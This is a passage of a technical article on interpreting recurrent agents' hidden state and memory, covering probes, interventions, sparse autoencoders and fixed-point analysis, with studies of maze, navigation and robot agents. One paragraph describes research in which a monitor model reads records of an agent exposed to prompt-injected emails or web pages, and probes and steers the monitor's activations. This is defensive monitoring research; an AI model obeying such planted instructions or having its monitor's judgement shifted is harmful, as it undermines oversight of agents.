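# Interpreting the internal state and external memory of recurrent agents

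## What a recurrent agent carries from one step to the next

A recurrent agent chooses its actions using both its current observation and a running summary of its past. It is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The summary is a vector of numbers called the *hidden state*, which the network recomputes at every step. Engineers use such networks for tasks in which a single observation leaves out something that matters, such as what was behind a door that has since closed.

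Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does from the numbers inside it. For recurrent agents, researchers disagree about what the explanation should look like. Some want a list of what the hidden state encodes, where it encodes each item, and how each item affects the output. Others want an account of how the state changes over time and exchanges information with the agent's external memory.

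In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) built a simulated T-maze, a wide corridor that ends in a left arm and a right arm, with a reward at the end of one of them. A tile at the start of the corridor is grass if the reward is on the left and sand if it is on the right. The agent observes only the tiles next to its own, so the two versions of the maze look identical from the middle of the corridor. An agent that reliably turns the correct way must therefore have carried one bit of information down the corridor somehow.

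### The loop between agent and world

Let $w_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ (the layout of the maze and the agent's position in it), $o_t$ the observation, $h_t$ the hidden state and $a_t$ the action. Four relations connect them:

$$o_t = O(w_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = g(w_t, a_t).$$

The function $O$ reduces the world to the few tiles around the agent. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action. The *update rule* $f$ computes the next hidden state from the current one and the observation, and is the same at every step. Both $f$ and $\pi$ are parts of the network. The function $g$ represents the maze's rules, which may involve chance.

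Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write the agent's half of the loop this way. Déletang and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the observation first enters a memory state and the action depends only on that state. The two versions agree if we treat the pair $(h_t, o_t)$ as the memory state.

At the first step in the maze, the hidden state is blank and the observation includes the cue. The update rule produces one vector after grass, $h^{g}$, and another after sand, $h^{s}$. For the rest of the corridor the network receives the same observation, plain floor, in both cases, and the hard part is keeping the two vectors distinct without any help from the input. If $f$ ever maps them to the same vector, nothing inside the network can restore the difference. At the junction, $\pi$ has to favour left given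 the state that develops from $h^{g}$ and right given the state that develops from $h^{s}$.

That description assumes that the agent walks the same line down the corridor whichever cue it encountered. If it instead drifts to one wall after grass and to the other after sand, its later observations differ, and $w_t$ also carries the bit. Li and colleagues therefore treat world and hidden state as one joint state, $(w_t, h_t)$, since neither can be updated without the other.

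### Four places to keep the past

The network's weights, the numbers that define $f$ and $\pi$, store what is true across all episodes, such as the rule "grass means left", which the agent can learn in training. The weights normally stay constant while the agent acts, so they cannot store which tile appeared in the current episode.

The hidden state can carry information from one step to the next. Its size is fixed, however long the corridor is, so new information has to share space with what is already stored. Many set-ups reset the hidden state at the end of an episode, but Li and colleagues train agents that keep theirs across episodes while the task stays the same.

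An agent can also keep information in a store outside the network, such as a memory matrix, a database or a file of notes. It writes "grass" at the first step and looks it up at the junction. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines external memory as information that is held outside the model's parameters and state, and that the agent reads and writes through explicit operations. In the equations, such a store can count as part of the world, with writing as a kind of action and reading as a kind of observation.

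Finally, the agent can leave the information in the arrangement of the world. After seeing grass, it follows the left wall, and at the junction it turns towards whichever wall it is touching, so the network no longer has to store the cue. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with a recurrent layer and one without. The agent without it still reached the correct end with a probability of about 0.98, compared with 0.996 for the recurrent one. Pushing each agent to the opposite wall mid-corridor reveals where it keeps the cue, which watching alone does not. In what follows, *external memory* includes the arrangement of the world as well as stores such as databases.

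Most current language models are transformers. An ordinary transformer keeps its context, which is the whole sequence of inputs so far, and cached intermediate results for each item in it (the key-value cache, which Huang and colleagues count as internal memory). Both grow with every step, so a transformer passes no fixed-size state from one step to the next. At the junction, it can compute directly on the cue tile while that tile remains in its context, whereas a recurrent network has only what $f$ has preserved of it. If the context is limited and the cue drops out, the transformer also needs the cue to be stored somewhere else.

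### Reading the state, changing it and following it

A *feature* is a property of the input, the world or the agent's plans that an investigator can read from a pattern of activity in the network. One candidate here is "the cue was grass". It may correspond to a single unit, or to a direction in hidden-state space to which hundreds of units each contribute a little.

To test whether the hidden state encodes a property, the investigator trains a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the property from that state. She runs a thousand episodes, records $h_t$ halfway down the corridor in each, labels each recording with its cue, fits a linear boundary to most of the recordings, and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that $h_t$ contains the information, but not whether $\pi$ uses it.

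A network can fail to use information correctly even when that information is recoverable from its hidden state. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied networks that forecast time series. They could recover some properties, such as the slope of a trend, from the hidden state, but the forecast didn't respond correctly when those properties changed. Modifying the hidden state directly produced the correct response. Changing the input had often moved the state in a different direction from the one required for the correct output.

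So a probe needs to be paired with an *intervention*, a change that the investigator makes to the state, the memory or the world to see how behaviour changes. In the maze, she could copy the hidden state from a grass episode into a sand episode just before the junction. If the agent now turns left, the copied state contained something that drives the turn. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. Ablations need careful interpretation because the component may never be zero in normal operation, so odd behaviour afterwards may reflect the unusual state. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists probes and activation patching among the field's standard tools, along with visualisation and automated circuit search.

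A *trajectory* is the sequence of hidden states that the agent passes through in an episode. The trajectories for grass and sand episodes start at the same point and separate at the cue. The same idea applies outside mazes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) treats sentences as trajectories through a recurrent network's hidden-state space, and contrasts this with methods that score how much each input word contributed to one output.

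A good explanation of an agent predicts what it will do after an intervention and in cases that weren't used to build the explanation. Déletang and colleagues give an example from another T-maze, one without a memory cue. They trained one agent in mazes where the floor material always matched the side of the reward. It collected the reward about 99 times in 100 in such mazes, so the explanation that it heads for the reward fitted every observation. When they chose the side of the reward independently of the floor, the agent reached it with a probability of 0.54 on the left and 0.47 on the right, close to chance. Changing the floor controlled its choice almost perfectly. Before these interventions, the agent had looked as good as one trained on all four combinations of floor and side. That second agent found the reward with a probability of 0.996 wherever they put it.

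### The case for a catalogue

Most work on breaking networks down into features belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field's aim as identifying the features, circuits and learned algorithms that produce a network's behaviour. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction matches one concept a person can name.

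For a recurrent agent, the argument in favour of this programme follows directly from the equations. The action depends on the past only through the present hidden state and the present observation:

$$P(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, \text{everything earlier}) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

An investigator who could read $h_t$ completely and knew how $\pi$ uses everything in it would learn nothing more about the probabilities of the next action from the agent's history. The cue can affect the turn at the junction only through the hidden state and what the agent observes there. Even if the agent has recorded the cue on the wall, that information has to come back in through $o_t$.

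A catalogue can include circuits as well as labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. This definition requires a graph without loops. A recurrent network has a loop, but an investigator can unroll it by drawing a separate copy of the network for each step and adding edges from each copy to the next, so the graph grows with the length of the episode.

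### The case for dynamics

The equation above describes only one step, so the table below follows a made-up agent over ten tiles. The agent's hidden state is a single number, and its policy turns left if the number is positive and right if it is negative. Grass sets the number to 0.96. For each of three possible update rules for the plain corridor, the table shows the state after ten tiles, first undisturbed and then with 0.5 subtracted at the start. The last two columns subtract another 0.5 just before the junction.

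| Update rule | Ten tiles, undisturbed | Knock, then ten tiles | Another knock | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h' = 0.9h$ | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.34 | right (wrong) |
| $h' = h$ | 0.96 | 0.46 | −0.04 | right (wrong) |
| $h' = \tanh(2h)$ | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.46 | left (correct) |

Just after the cue, the three agents have the same hidden state and the same policy, so a catalogue of what their states mean would have the same entry for each: a positive state means grass and favours turning left. A researcher who reads the state again at the junction can predict every turn correctly, but she could not tell from the first reading alone which agents would go wrong. For that, she needs to know how each agent's rule changes the state. Under one rule the state fades, under another it stays wherever a disturbance leaves it, and under the $\tanh$ rule it returns to 0.96, which is (to two decimals) a fixed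 point, a state that the rule maps to itself. She also cannot tell from the value 0.96 how the agent reached it.

Neuroscientists have worked with this way of thinking for some time. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, collect the firing rates of $N$ neurons into one vector $x$, the population state, and write

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x(t), u(t)),$$

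where $u$ is the input from outside. It is the update rule again, in continuous time. Their introductory example is a frictionless pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. An arrow at every point of the plane of positions and velocities gives the direction in which a pendulum in that state will move next, and the arrows together summarise all its possible swings. A push with a finger drives the pendulum off its path while the push lasts; afterwards it follows the arrows again from wherever it has ended up. Vyas and colleagues ask the same of a neural circuit: how do $f$ and $u$ together produce the movement of the state that amounts to a decision, a memory or a reach of the arm? They often train a recurrent network on the same task or on the recordings, with a simple linear readout $y = Cx$, and study its equations as a stand-in for the brain's.

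*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review, recounts that research on the motor cortex traditionally described each neuron by its tuning, meaning how its activity varies with muscle activity or features of the movement. The tuning turned out to be mixed and to vary with time, which made it hard to say what either the single neurons or the population were computing. This difficulty was part of the motivation for the dynamical approach, which starts from the population and works back to the neurons. The review describes this approach as now widespread in systems neuroscience.

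The other levels of description are still needed. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* uses the example of a one-bit memory much like the corridor's, and argues that a satisfying account must cover the task, the flow of the state that performs it, and how neural activity implements that flow.

### What exactly is in dispute

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies to AI a distinction that David Barack and John Krakauer drew in 2021 between two views of the brain, which they call Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian. In the Sherringtonian view, specific neurons and their connections carry out particular computations, as in a reflex. The Hopfieldian view, which they favour, describes a space of representations and the system's movement within it, and single neurons matter for what they contribute to that space.

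The contrast fits this dispute only loosely. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is already a direction across many units, so a catalogue of these features can describe what the network represents in Hopfieldian terms and still leave out how the network's state moves over time.

Some feature researchers are now trying to account for time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the training objective of sparse autoencoders amounts to assuming that the concepts active at one moment are independent of those active at the next. The assumption fails badly for language models. In the models they measured, the preceding 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the present activation. Their replacement splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. The method in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*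 (2026) instead learns a timescale for each feature. In both models examined there, the slow features were harder to explain from the surrounding text than the fast ones, which is a problem for cataloguing memory because memory changes slowly.

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) presents its measures of organisation over time as a complement to probing and causal intervention. Without labels, nobody could tell from a map of flows that one side of it means grass.

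Both camps accept that $f$ exists and that hidden states encode things. The weights determine $f$ and $\pi$ completely, so in principle everything is available to both camps. They disagree about which description a person needs to predict the agent. The fading, the holding and the recovery may all follow from the catalogue and its circuits, if it is detailed enough. Or they may be properties of how the whole state moves, which no list of parts reveals, and need their own description. The disagreement is harder to settle because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out, mechanistic interpretability still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

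## Reading features out of the hidden state

To catalogue the features in a recurrent agent's hidden state, an investigator first freezes the weights, runs the agent through many episodes and saves $h_t$ at every step. She also saves any facts about the world that she may want to look for later, such as the agent's position or the layout of the walls. A simulator supplies these facts even when the agent can't observe them. She sets aside whole episodes for testing, and preferably whole mazes, because neighbouring steps have such similar hidden states that splitting them between the training and test sets would make the test data nearly the same as the training data.

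### Finding and labelling the features

For a yes-or-no property $y_t$, such as "the cue was grass", the simplest probe computes

$$\hat y_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $\hat y_t$ works as a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \big[\,y_t \log \hat y_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-\hat y_t)\,\big],$$

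while the agent's own weights stay as they are. The vector $w$ is a direction in hidden-state space, and the probe's answer depends only on how far the state lies along it. If the investigator also penalises the absolute sizes of the entries of $w$, most of them go to zero, and she learns how few units are enough to read the property.

The accuracy of a probe means little without a baseline. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) used probes to test whether models trained on simulated mazes had stored the layout of the walls. A constant guess was right 80.8% of the time in the smaller mazes and 78.3% in the larger ones. A second baseline, a probe that reads only an encoding of the current image, shows how well the layout can be predicted without memory. In the larger mazes, the models with memory barely beat this baseline.

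A probe only finds what the investigator thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert h_t - D z_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\Big), \qquad z_t = \mathrm{enc}(h_t),$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions in the dictionary, and $z_t$ lists how active each of them is at step $t$. The encoder is usually a single layer. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the state. The second, usually the sum of the absolute values in $z_t$, rewards using few directions at once, and some versions replace it with a fixed budget of active features. The dictionaries in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, have 16,384 features and a budget of 20 per token.

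The result is a set of numbered directions without names. To name one, an investigator collects the moments when it is most active, guesses what they have in common, and checks whether the guess predicts its activity at other moments. For language models, researchers often use a second language model to do both the guessing and the checking.

### Changing the state to test a feature

Let $d_j$ be the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ its activity. Three common interventions are

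$$h' = h - z_j d_j \;\;\text{(ablation)}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha d_j \;\;\text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h^{\text{donor}} \;\;\text{(transplant)}.$$

Ablating a feature tests whether the agent needs it, and steering tests whether strengthening it changes behaviour as expected. A transplant moves all or part of a hidden state from another episode or agent, so the investigator doesn't need to know which directions matter. Researchers have used probes to look for plans in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and have steered the states of recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV.

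In a recurrent agent, the update rule may amplify or erase an edit made at step $t$ as it computes later states. A failed edit can therefore mean that the feature was irrelevant or that later updates erased the change. The investigator can repeat the edit at every step to counter the update rule, but this may put the agent in states it would never reach by itself.

### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

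In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start, but no other information about the house. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees, or stop. Its network is a three-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps. The hidden state has 3,072 numbers in total.

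In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Its path efficiency was 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failed episodes counted as zero. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46% on this measure, even with an oracle choosing whether to turn left or right.

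The agent has no collision sensor, but a linear probe on its hidden state predicted whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy on new data. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 units reached 96%. This is an ideal feature to catalogue because it can be named, can be read from a few units, and is obviously useful to an agent that feels its way along walls.

The layout of the house is harder to find with a linear probe, so Wijmans and colleagues tested for it using a second agent. When the first agent reached the goal, they copied its final hidden state into the second agent, placed that agent at the start and had it make the same journey. The second agent had the same architecture, and they had trained it separately to use such hidden states. No training signal flowed back to the first agent, so nothing encouraged it to store information for the second.

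The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Some of this gain isn't due to memory, because the second agents never faced the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. A fairer comparison is with two control groups, one given a blank memory and the other given the state of an untrained network that the experimenters had moved along the same path. Agents with real memories beat both groups by 13 points. The memories helped equally on the way back from the goal to the start, which a stored list of moves might not have done. In episodes where the first agent had taken a poor route, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path, so it cut across floor that neither had visited.

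Wijmans and colleagues then trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the final hidden state, marking where the agent could and couldn't walk within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the hidden state came from an untrained agent. The trained agent's hidden state was therefore necessary for a good plan, but it didn't contain the whole plan, because the drawing network had been trained on many houses and could fill in likely walls, such as a second wall parallel to the first in a corridor.

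The memories were also selective. Other decoders estimated where the agent had been some number of steps earlier. For positions a hundred steps back, their average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a state from an unrelated journey. The errors were larger for detours, where the agent had looped out and back. The loss of these detours from memory explains some of the second agent's shortcuts.

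These experiments show what information the memory holds and that a trained network can use it, but they show less about how the first agent used it. Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agent's memory mattered by rebuilding its state from only the last $k$ observations. With $k=1$ the agent almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000. They don't claim a complete account of how the network builds its map, and the process that adds a wall to the map after a collision remains undescribed. They also found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that had a depth camera.

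### Small memory circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a model of its world and practises inside it. As *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out, its state has a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $s_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat s_t \sim p(\hat s_t \mid h_t).$$

The second formula uses the new observation. The third predicts the random part without that observation, so the agent can run the model forward to generate imagined episodes and train its policy on them.

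In the workshop paper *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the smallest circuit, or subset of the agent's parameters, that could still remember and act. Methods of this kind usually attach an adjustable switch to each parameter and train the switches to turn off as many parameters as possible while preserving performance. The smallest circuits retained full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters. Sobotka then edited the network by gradient descent to change the agent's behavior, using the circuits to decide where to edit. The edits had an average success rate of 90%.

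The edits are the stronger evidence. They show that the circuits are good places to change the agent's behaviour, and changing behaviour is one of the main practical reasons for having a catalogue. The 0.16% result shows that a small part of the agent is sufficient, but not whether the intact agent relies on that part alone. Sobotka also found that the circuits emerge early in training and that applying them as masks to undertrained agents improved those agents. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of training a network, so a mask can add competence as well as reveal it, and some of the skill in a 0.16% circuit may come from the search that selected it.

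### Information that is present but unused

Yang and colleagues' forecasting networks encoded properties that the forecasts didn't respond to correctly. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) checked for a similar gap in robot policies that receive a camera image, the previous image and a written instruction. These policies are transformers, so their "history" is a set of activations computed from the previous image rather than a hidden state.

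They first trained linear probes to recover the previous scene $x_{t-1}$ from the history activations. In Octo-Small, a policy with 27 million parameters, the probes explained up to about 39% of its variance. But two successive camera images are almost the same, so a probe can score well by reading the present. Liao and Cao therefore predicted $x_{t-1}$ from the current image, subtracted that prediction, and trained probes on the remainder:

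$$A_4 = R^2\big(\text{history activations} \to x_{t-1} - \hat x_{t-1\mid t}\big).$$

The best score across 81 versions of the probe was 0.019. Nearly everything the first probes had recovered about the past was also in the present image.

To test whether the history affected the robot's movements, they replaced the history at a given layer with that from another episode and measured how far the chosen action shifted. They subtracted the shift from swapping an episode's history with itself, which isn't zero because the policy samples its actions at random. Then they compared ordinary inputs with inputs whose current image was black. At layer 4, blacking out the image raised the effect of the swap by 0.054 (95% interval 0.028 to 0.079). At layer 6 the difference was −0.005, indistinguishable from zero, although the probes could still recover the previous scene from the last layer. Blurring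 or partly covering the image produced no significant increase.

Liao and Cao conclude that this policy uses its history only as a fallback, when it can see almost nothing. Their measurements support a slightly weaker claim. At the input layer, the swap shifted the action by 0.356 even with the current image intact, compared with 0.481 when it was blacked out. The early layers therefore respond to the history in normal conditions, though possibly only because a foreign scene disturbs them. Some of the decline with depth also comes from the test itself, since a later swap leaves fewer layers in which the policy could read the replacement. In a second test, which blocked the policy's access to the history instead of replacing it, the effect also dropped sharply at layer 6, but a small effect remained.

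CronusVLA, a policy with a different architecture, showed the opposite pattern. It also held almost no information unique to the past, but its reliance on history fell from 0.050 to 0.036 when the image went black, and transplanted history pulled its action towards the donor's. The two policies would therefore share the catalogue entry "previous scene, decodable, redundant", even though they differed in when that information mattered and in whether an investigator could use it to steer the policy.

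These experiments used about 250 pairs of images, and the policies never acted on the results. The probes also tested only for the previous scene, but the policies might store something more abstract, such as progress through the task.

Defenders of catalogues can reply that the audit is the proper way to make one, because it records what a feature adds to the present observation and then uses interventions to find out when the feature matters. In the T-maze, a feature that encodes the cue easily passes the first check, since an agent that walks the same line after either cue sees nothing halfway down the corridor that reveals which cue it was given. Training gave the robot policies little need to retain information missing from the current image, because they imitated demonstrations in which that image nearly always determines the right action. A search found something like a natural obstruction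 in only 3 of the 250 pairs.

### Memories that no single direction captures

Probes and sparse autoencoders look for features that lie along directions. Suppose that an agent stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, in a hidden state that is a single number:

$$h = a + 0.1\,b.$$

| $h$ | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| $b$ | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

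A threshold at zero reads $a$ perfectly, but the best threshold for $b$ is right in only three cases out of four, because $b$ alternates in value as $h$ increases. If the four cases are equally common, a linear regression of $b$ on $h$ explains only $0.01/1.01$ of the variance, or about 1%. We can still recover $b$ in two steps. The sign of $h$ gives $a$, and subtracting $a$ from $h$ leaves $0.1b$, whose sign gives $b$.

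Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small recurrent networks that do much the same with whole sequences. They trained networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. The networks were GRUs, which update their state by

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\odot h_{t-1} + g_t \odot u_t,$$

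where $u_t$ is the proposed new content, the gate $g_t$ (between 0 and 1 for each unit) sets how much of it enters, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether each position in the sequence had its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for the symbol at that position. They searched for the best such subspaces, swapped the contents of some of them between two sequences and checked whether the network then repeated the intended mixture. They also tested subspaces for pairs of adjacent symbols. Neither hypothesis held in the smallest networks, even though those networks repeated at least 95% of sequences without an error.

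In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, which suggested that each symbol kept the same direction wherever it occurred and that its position determined only its size. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the largest size, receives it back as its next input, removes it from the state, and outputs the one that is now largest.

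To test this, they learned a vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position, and replaced symbol $p$ at position $j$ with symbol $q$ by

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_q - e_p).$$

The table gives the accuracy of each kind of intervention by the number of units in the network.

| Intervention | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
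| One subspace per adjacent pair | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One scale per position | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The largest networks were big enough to use separate subspaces, and they did. The scale-based intervention worked on them too, even though a scale-based account isn't the best description of those networks. So a successful intervention supports an account but doesn't rule out others.

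In the 64-unit network, a nonlinear probe trained to read the whole sequence at once failed, as the linear one had. The probes that succeeded removed one symbol at a time. The nonlinear probe's failure limits what one can conclude from Zhang's finding, in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, that nonlinear probes did only marginally better than linear ones on two models of Atari games, a transformer and an image-generating diffusion network. The similar scores suggest that the information the probes find is mostly linear, but both kinds of probe could miss an onion code.

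A catalogue of features can include onion codes if each entry gives a symbol's direction and a position's scale, along with instructions for peeling. Csordás and colleagues show that these are enough to decompose the state and nearly reconstruct it. Editing is even simpler than reading. In the two-bit example, subtracting 0.2 from $h$ changes $b$ from $+1$ to $-1$ whatever $a$ is, while subtracting 2 would change $a$ instead. Both bits use the same direction, so a catalogue that listed the direction without the step size would be wrong about one of them.

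Nobody yet knows how common such codes are. The task was simple, onion codes work only when memories are read back in a fixed order, and the networks did not use them when they had more space. But an agent that has to fit a long history into a small state faces the kind of constraint that produced them.

### Features that last

Lubana and colleagues derive the independence assumption of standard sparse autoencoders by reading the training objective as a statement about probability. The reconstruction error then plays the part of a likelihood and the sparsity penalty that of a prior, the probability assigned to the features before seeing any data. The objective adds up one penalty per step, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

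$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big).$$

This product is the independence assumption. Since each factor is the same, it also means that the expected number of active features never changes.

Language-model activations violate both assumptions. They depend strongly on preceding tokens, and Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions the activations effectively occupy rose steadily through a text, while it stayed nearly flat for an artificial signal with constant statistics. When the activations near some point vary in at least as many dimensions as the number of features the autoencoder can activate at once, it has to describe neighbouring points with different sets of features, so one smoothly changing quantity appears as several unrelated features.

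This argument is limited because the data can override a prior. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that after an ordinary feature becomes active, later activations stay aligned with its direction for a while, and for longer in real documents than in texts spliced together from unrelated sentences. A standard dictionary therefore reflects some structure over time, although it doesn't make that structure explicit.

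In their replacement, Temporal Feature Analysis, Lubana and colleagues write each activation as

$$x_t = D(z^{p}_t + z^{n}_t) + \text{error},$$

where $z^{p}_t$ is a weighted combination of encoded past activations and $z^{n}_t$ is a sparse code for the remainder. Only the second part carries the sparsity penalty, so the method assumes independence over time for the new information alone. The present activation helps to choose the weights on the past, so the first part is a little more than a pure forecast.

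On Gemma-2-2B, a transformer language model with about two billion parameters, the method reconstructed the activations about as well as standard autoencoders, and its predictable and new parts separated slow changes from fast ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow half of the signal, and the new part scored 0.75 against the fast half. Standard autoencoders scored at most 0.37 against the slow half and 0.54 against the fast half. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was much more similar for two words from the same event than for two words from different events. Standard autoencoders largely did not show this difference.

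*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to image generators, which run the same network repeatedly to turn noise into a picture. Before training the autoencoder, the researchers use a linear rule to predict each step's activations from the previous step, then subtract the prediction. The resulting features explained more of the unpredicted changes (31% of the variance against 18%) but less of the raw activations (47% against 58%).

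The method in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* adds just one number per feature. Each feature $j$ has a momentary activity $m_{j,t}$ and a running value $r_{j,t}$, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from the running values:

$$r_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, r_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\, m_{j,t}.$$

Training sets $\lambda_j$, up to a maximum of 0.999. At $\lambda_j = 0.9$, about 35% of an earlier contribution remains after ten tokens; at 0.999, 99% does. In the two transformers tested, most features were fast and a small fraction were slow. In Gemma-2-2B, the automatic explanations scored 0.79 for the slowest 1% of features, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half. As a group, though, the slow features tracked the subject of a text almost as well as features the researchers had picked using subject labels.

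A more practical test used records of a language-model agent that had encountered malicious instructions in an email or web page but had not carried out the attack. A second model, Gemma-2-2B, read these records as a monitor. The researchers trained a probe on the monitor's activations at the end of the suspicious passage and applied it to text up to 350 tokens later. The fast features detected the attack best at first, but their accuracy then fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. Some of that signal persists because the equation for $r_{j,t}$ carries it forward, even if the monitor's activations do not. The researchers therefore steered the monitor's activations along the directions of the slow features, which shifted its judgement more consistently than steering along those of the other features. Neither test shows an effect on the original agent.

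Researchers have not yet shown how well these time-aware dictionaries work on the hidden state of a recurrent agent, where the update rule determines how long a feature lasts. A dictionary with one fixed decay rate per feature would suit the corridor agent whose state shrank to nine-tenths of its value at each tile, but would suit the $\tanh$ agent less well. After a disturbance, the $\tanh$ agent's state climbs back to 0.96 with no new evidence about the cue. The dictionary would have to record this recovery as new activity in the feature, which would leave the source of that activity unexplained.

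## Following the hidden state: fixed points, linearisation and attractors

A graph of the rule $h' = \tanh(2h)$ is enough to show why the $\tanh$ agent's state recovers after a disturbance. When the hidden state is a thousand numbers instead of one, an investigator needs a method for finding the states where the network comes to rest and working out what happens near them. Sussillo and Barak (2012) introduced the now-standard method in *Opening the Black Box*.

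### Finding where the state stands still

Sussillo and Barak wrote their method for networks that change continuously. For a network that updates in steps, with $x$ for its input (an agent's observation), the procedure is:

1. Freeze the weights and hold the input $x$ at one value. If cues are brief, the usual choice is zero, the input between cues.
2. Run the network on its task and save several hundred of the hidden states it visits.
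3. Starting from each saved state, adjust $h$ to minimise $q(h) = \tfrac12\lVert f(h,x) - h\rVert^2$.
4. At each minimum $h^*$, compute the Jacobian $J$, the matrix whose entry $J_{ij} = \partial f_i/\partial h_j$ gives the change in number $i$ of the next state per small change in number $j$ of the present one.
5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $J$.

The function $q$ is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it equals zero at fixed points and nowhere else. Close to a fixed point, the update rule is almost linear. If the state starts a small displacement $\delta$ away, then

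$$f(h^* + \delta, x) \approx h^* + J\delta,$$

and after $k$ steps the displacement is about $J^k\delta$. Along an eigenvector of $J$, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. It shrinks if $|\lambda| < 1$ and grows if $|\lambda| > 1$, and a complex $\lambda$ also makes it rotate. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, the fixed point is an attractor. For a shrinking displacement, setting $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant

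$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|},$$

the number of steps in which the displacement falls to about 37% of its original size.

Running the network until it settles is a simpler way to find attractors, but it misses *saddles*, which are fixed points that attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. A saddle with a single repelling direction draws in states from a large region and sends each to one of two attractors, depending on which side of the saddle it arrives on, so saddles are often involved in a network's decisions.

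At some minima, $q$ is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak call these slow points. They matter because few tasks require a network to remember anything forever, so a state that drifts negligibly within one episode works as well as a fixed one.

### Two memories made of one number

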